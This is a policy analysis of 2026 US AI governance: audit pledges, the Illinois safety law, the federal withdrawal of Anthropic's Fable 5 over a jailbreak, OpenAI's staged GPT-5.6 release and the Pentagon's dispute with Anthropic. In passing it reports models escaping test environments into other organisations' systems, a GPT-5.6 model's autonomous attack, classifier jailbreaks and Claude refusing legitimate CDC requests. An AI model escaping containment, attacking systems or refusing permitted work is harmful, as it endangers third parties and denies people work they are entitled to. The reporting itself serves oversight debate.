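Illinois enacted a tougher version of the audit requirement almost three months before the Accord, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York by making developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the thresholds and penalties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the rules on audit results.

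| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | The six signatories | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether the company's controls operate as intended | Whether the company complies with the Act |
| Timing | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Every year, with the duty starting on 1 January 2028 |
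| Results | Go to a committee of the company's board | Subject to legal rules on reporting, retention and publication |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The Illinois fines are small. The maximum of $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for the audit rule, and according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day it signed the Accord. The requirement to publish is probably a greater incentive, because customers, investors and journalists can read about a failed audit, whereas under the Accord a company can keep a bad report private.

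Audits under the Illinois Act still have weaknesses. A developer writes its own safety framework, much as a signatory of the Accord sets its own internal standards, so an auditor may spend a good deal of time checking a company against its own promises. But the Act requires the framework to address certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the dangers of using models inside the company. The company must also publish the framework, so outsiders can see if the promises are weak. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so much depends on that office's interest in doing so.

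The Accord's advantage is that its auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires any. That year could be valuable if the auditors start work promptly and labs let them see what they need.

### Whether the pledges can change a decision

Neither pledge identifies a test result that would stop a release. The 2023 signatories promised to have outsiders look for dangers in their models, but a company could keep that promise and still release a model whatever they found. The Accord is better in this respect because it makes a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. A committee that took the job seriously could delay a release, but the text does not require companies to fix problems first.

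The Accord provides for auditors to check whether a lab's monitor works as intended, but it does not clearly provide for them to judge whether the lab's intention was any good. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to raise the alarm when a test model contacts more than 100 outside computers. A model that breaks into three hospitals would not set it off, and an auditor could still truthfully report that the monitor was operating as intended.

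Musk signed, but said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That is a little unfair to the auditors, who are supposed to be independent, but it describes the regular meetings well, where the companies will write the standards for their own industry.

Labs can also stop a release without any pledge. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the Accord's measures. If a signatory delays a model next year, the delay alone will not show that the Accord caused it.

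### Whether they reduce the risk

The Accord has a clearer target than most of the 2023 promises because it names the kind of accident that had just happened. Some of the causes are easy to inspect. In the four cases that Anthropic reported, its models reached the internet from test environments before accessing other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino. An auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and a lab can close the connection the same day. Barbry argued that an audit would not stop such incidents, which is true if the auditor only checks the paperwork afterwards.

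Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the Accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His defence is reasonable for technical controls, where a detailed law might soon be out of date. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

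Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Developers gain from releasing a model early, while the public bears much of the harm if it goes wrong. Auditors may catch some mistakes, but they do not remove this incentive to hurry. The Accord contains no promise to slow down, although Amodei had been calling for a slowdown for weeks. After signing, he called the Accord "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and defended it as something "the whole industry could come to". Such broad appeal may be the best case for so modest a text, but Microsoft and Amazon did not join.

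### Whether they last

The 2023 commitments formally remained in place after the Biden administration, which had obtained them, left office. It is unknown whether the companies' conduct also lasted, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, when Biden was still president. Scoring the same 16 companies again on the same 30 indicators would be a fair test of what they kept doing after the White House lost interest.

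It is too early to apply this test to the Accord. The Accord may prove more durable than its lack of penalties suggests, because an auditor with a contract and a board committee with regular meetings are harder to abandon quietly than a general promise to be careful. However, Illinois law will require any signatory it covers to have an independent auditor by 2028, and those companies knew this before they signed the Accord. If they still have auditors in 2029, it may be because of the law rather than the Accord.

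## Requests to hold back a model: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, three months before the Accord, federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers known to the government. Both models were available to the general public by 9 July.

### A signing cancelled and an order signed

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying in. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar", had phoned the president that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks relayed a fear that a voluntary review of new models could become de facto licensing, in which labs need permission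 in practice although no law requires it.

The draft would have let labs give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A long review delays sales. Frazier and Rozenshtein also wondered whether CAISI could keep up, since labs had recently released six models in three months.

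Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with a limit of 30 days. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and a voluntary framework, while others had pushed for a mandatory one (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any licensing requirement and gives agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Anthropic released its next models a week after the signing, when the disclaimer was public but the framework did not yet exist.

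### From a phone call to an export ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations in the Project Glasswing programme, for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was available to the public. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the public launch depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

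Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models.

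On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

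The letter was binding, so the informal pressure came in the ultimatum before it and in the later talks about what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back.

Export law was poorly suited to the danger because it separates users by nationality. The letter barred foreign users with harmless purposes but let American criminals keep using a model with a known jailbreak. The letter also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards and Mythos users already had a version with fewer safeguards.

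### The officials' case

Officials had other reasons to worry about Mythos. Some weeks earlier the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly when the government asked. But The Washington Post reported that the longer list had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over its contract.

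In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". According to the government, officials had made it clear that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order, and Anthropic then brushed off their concerns. An official also claimed that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

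Outsiders cannot determine who was rude to whom on those calls, but a faster or humbler reply would probably not have led to a fix in time. Ninety minutes is very little time to reproduce a jailbreak, train a new safeguard and check that it works. Withdrawing the model was the only sure way to meet the deadline.

The officials' better argument is that they did not know how serious the problem was. Someone who has just heard that people got past a dangerous model's safeguards cannot tell at once how much of its capability they have reached. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was true, each day online gave criminals a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. The government could also reverse a withdrawal later, unlike the harm from an attack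 on a hospital.

This is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for a pause that lasted until the end of the month. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said none was required to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and others tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. But the government let the launch go ahead after that testing and acted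 the day after Jassy's call, so the call very likely influenced its decision.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic gave its fullest account on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested on that task could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

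Anthropic said the jailbreak reached only a "safety margin". The company sets its safety classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them without obtaining dangerous help. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

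Anthropic's claim contradicts what officials told Fox Business. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is more credible because it is specific. The officials published no evidence, while Anthropic named the models it had tried, including models from two competitors, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which was in the best position to judge, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. But the public has only Anthropic's account of this. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models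 while agencies carried out the June order.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only one known technique and applies to single attempts. If a classifier blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, repeated attempts resemble one another and are easier for the company to notice. Anthropic also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

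The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. When Fable blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses such requests, the classifier moves the work to another model and does little to prevent the behaviour that caused the dispute.

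On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic at the same time announced four undertakings:

1. **Early access.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, government partners will receive the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
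2. **Sharing information.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and let the government test the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
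4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says that these measures combine new proposals with nearly two years of existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure added. They contain no dates or quantities. The second is the easiest to enforce, because officials will eventually learn of a serious jailbreak that Anthropic did not report and can ask why. The third could help CAISI a great deal because its budget is small, but an inspector that borrows computers from a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

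Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many different kinds of attack |
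| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right, which would favor the company. Still, the criteria cover the questions officials needed to answer on 12 June, and a shared scale would have let both sides debate those questions as well as Amodei's whereabouts.

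The proposal does not set a score at which a lab must withdraw a model. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. For this class, the company promised to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and opened a programme for researchers to submit them.

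### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The source gave the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason.

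OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to "the government picking the customers".

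Altman's distinction is useful. Testing can reveal a flaw that the lab then repairs. A customer list leaves the model unchanged but temporarily restricts who can use it, which helps if the customers spend that time repairing their own systems. The June order does allow for labs and officials choosing early users together, so Quartz (2026) was only partly right that the list went beyond the order's voluntary review. But the order let the lab choose whether to take part, under a framework that agencies had not yet finished.

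CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the administration cleared the way for a general release, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

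It is unclear what the 13 days of limited access achieved. Before the preview, OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its safeguards and planned two more weeks of human testing. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced one that worked. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced a flaw that CAISI had found or a change that OpenAI had made because of it. The testers may have found something and kept it secret, or they may have found nothing, in which case the delay mostly gave OpenAI time for tests it had already planned.

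Vetting customers also protects only against misuse by outsiders, not against a model that attacks someone without a customer asking it to. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by early August one of the advanced GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

### The framework few people could read

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed companies the final version at a meeting the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it. A month later, participants were still relying largely on their memory of it.

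Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the framework's main terms, as described by people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. Models that anyone can download are exempt, although *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding them.

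Officials encouraged labs to send versions for testing that were as close as possible to the public release. This avoids wasted effort because testers examine roughly what customers will get. But a lab that has nearly finished a model has the least time and desire to change it, and the voluntary framework gives officials no authority to move the launch date.

The secrecy is only partly defensible. The June order classifies the tests of hacking ability, which is reasonable because labs could otherwise train for them. But it does not classify the framework, and publishing the steps for submitting a model, or the grounds on which officials may object, would not help anyone cheat. In September, labs were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to telling companies "you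 know what I mean". The final version of the framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether later models went through the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, first to a limited group of organisations and then more widely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, after concluding that the model could reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the launch in terms of OpenAI's framework and does not mention a government review.

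It is equally unclear who controls access to the most capable versions. In July CNBC reported that the labs' lists of trusted partners would now need explicit government approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House replied that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* agreed with CNBC's sources and concluded that the government had gained control over distribution without legislation. By November, organisations that wanted the latest Mythos model for cybersecurity or biomedical research were applying to Anthropic, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That does not rule out an undisclosed government check.

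### Whether this amounts to licensing

The argument that the United States now licenses its most capable models has four premises:

1. A company is under a licensing system if it needs officials' agreement before it can sell a product, and risks a penalty for going ahead without it.
2. The letter to Anthropic showed that officials could take a model off the market within hours.
3. Officials have let other labs know that they could do the same again.
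4. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public until officials were satisfied.

The White House responds that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that companies make their own decisions. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable, and nobody has reported a threat against OpenAI.

Kessler's testimony makes that answer hard to accept, and the argument succeeds for a handful of labs. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models, and that companies were now aware of this if they were thinking of ignoring the process in the June order. That process is the voluntary framework, so Kessler, who heads the export bureau, had in effect told Congress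 that a lab could face consequences for declining it.

A licensing system normally has published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complains that the informal version has "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Both objections would be much weaker if Congress passed a licensing law with clear limits. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

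Frazier and Rozenshtein, by contrast, supported the draft order that Trump declined to sign in May, despite its drawbacks. They warned that without an orderly process, the response to a real threat would be whatever a White House under political pressure could "cook up in short order". Lutnick's letter came 17 days later. Their prediction was good, but the cancelled signing ceremony was not why the government lacked a process. If Trump had signed on 21 May with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on 20 July, well after Fable's release.

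Lawyers have focused on the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies its most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never before used it to shut out every foreign national. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design these powers for models that the public uses over the internet.

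Anthropic complied and negotiated, so those doubts went untested. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the talks. Kessler expects more rules on the release of advanced models. But when Representative Keith Self asked about the bureau's reliance on enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Whether the safety gains were genuine

Government pressure changed decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither White House pledge has clearly done. Anthropic withdrew two models and altered a safeguard, and OpenAI postponed a general release. But neither lab could have known beforehand which result would make the government object or which would satisfy it. During the June talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They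 eventually accepted a classifier that blocks one technique over 99 per cent of the time. A lab can learn from this to keep officials informed, but not how strong its next safeguards need to be.

Holding back Fable seems to have reduced risk only slightly, because weaker models could do the same things. Security also suffered, because trusted organisations went two weeks or more without Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws before criminals did. Pre-release access for government testers could be much more useful than the new classifier, provided that Anthropic acts on what they find. The benefit of holding back GPT-5.6 depends on how much its first customers repaired in 13 days, and nobody has published a figure.

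The safeguards show some signs of lasting. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong protections against misuse for hacking. But Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on such protections in the month before Fable 5 came out, so it evidently had its own reasons for wanting them. OpenAI may likewise have decided to slow Astra because of its own framework, the attack on Hugging Face, fear of a letter like Anthropic's, or some mixture of these.

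The most important result of the two episodes is probably the expectation that a lab will consult the federal government before releasing a very capable model. But that expectation rests on an unpublished framework and on export powers that no court has examined in this setting. A later administration could let the expectation lapse without repealing anything, or use the same powers to ask labs for something other than safety.

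## Pressure to remove safeguards: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also press a lab to weaken its safeguards. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. After the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to foreign suppliers that might sabotage American systems.

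The fullest account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin had both sides' emails and the Pentagon's file on its decision. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case.

### What each side wanted

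American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the two disputed uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the Pentagon wanted no restrictions even for the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the two disputed uses.

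Anthropic gave a different reason for each safeguard. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

These restrictions were fairly weak safeguards, and they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor block a forbidden request, so the restrictions would have worked only as far as the Pentagon chose to follow them.

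### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses AI, because the armed forces answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, while a company's chief executive does not answer to voters or soldiers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Allyn (2026) reports in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* that officials objected to a company dictating how the government used technology when every use would be lawful, and denied that they were fighting for surveillance or autonomous weapons as such.

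Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders told officials they would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin read it as an offer to be flexible about the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

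The Pentagon also worried that safeguards might block a needed request at a critical moment. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the company had acted in bad faith. But the refusals show that safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work, and a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

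The argument about who decides is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. A manufacturer that warns a customer its product is too unreliable for a job is giving technical advice, and it usually knows the product better than the customer does. Whether surveillance law protects Americans well enough is a political question, which Congress should answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) to leaving Americans' privacy to "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and an AI company.

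However, "any lawful use" is a weak limit if the law is out of date, and the Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be one of the few checks available until Congress acts.

The Pentagon could have bought the AI it wanted from another company without settling any of this, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help it switch.

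### From emails to an ultimatum

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract terms from December 2025 to early March 2026, in emails that Lin described as consistently respectful. In public, both sides were blunter. In a memorandum on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services and called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". That month Amodei published an essay urging "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers began to report the dispute.

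An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael never identified anything Anthropic had done to prevent it.

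Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

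Hegseth's demand was jawboning because he threatened Anthropic's business with other customers to win a contract term. Simply declining to buy Claude would have been an ordinary commercial decision.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

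Hegseth then announced the designation in a post, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Michael did not write the four-page memo justifying the designation until 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. Anthropic received the decision on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

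### The California rulings

Anthropic received two designation letters that day, each based on a different law, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. The company therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. While the case continued, it blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the first law. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes Lin as calling the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and alleged dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from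 lawfully changing suppliers.

The August judgment made Lin's findings final in that court. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Michael's memo was the most damaging evidence against the Pentagon. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" negotiation with Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat" partly because the company engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's press statements are weak evidence of whether it will tamper with its software.

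The history of the contract also undermined the Pentagon's explanation. The two limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. After the designation, other parts of the government continued to discuss using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

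The government's technical case weakened as the lawsuit went on. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Government lawyers stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only remaining difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

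That did not satisfy the first law, Section 3252, which covers the danger of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system, for example by planting harmful functions in it. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from doing any business with the company.

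Lin's ruling protects what Anthropic said about its limits. EFF points out that the ruling leaves open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are also protected speech. Lin did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, and rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. A lab can therefore argue publicly for a safeguard without being punished for doing so, but the Pentagon may still stop buying from it because of the safeguard.

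### The appeals court in Washington

Anthropic did worse under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under this law go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

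| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by "any person" that denies a product's function |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
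| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

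This argument is better than the one in Michael's memo because it does not depend on a secret switch. Testing might also miss a problem in a new version. Government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). But that is true of every lab's models, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

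Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so it should also mean something deceptive. Otherwise, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

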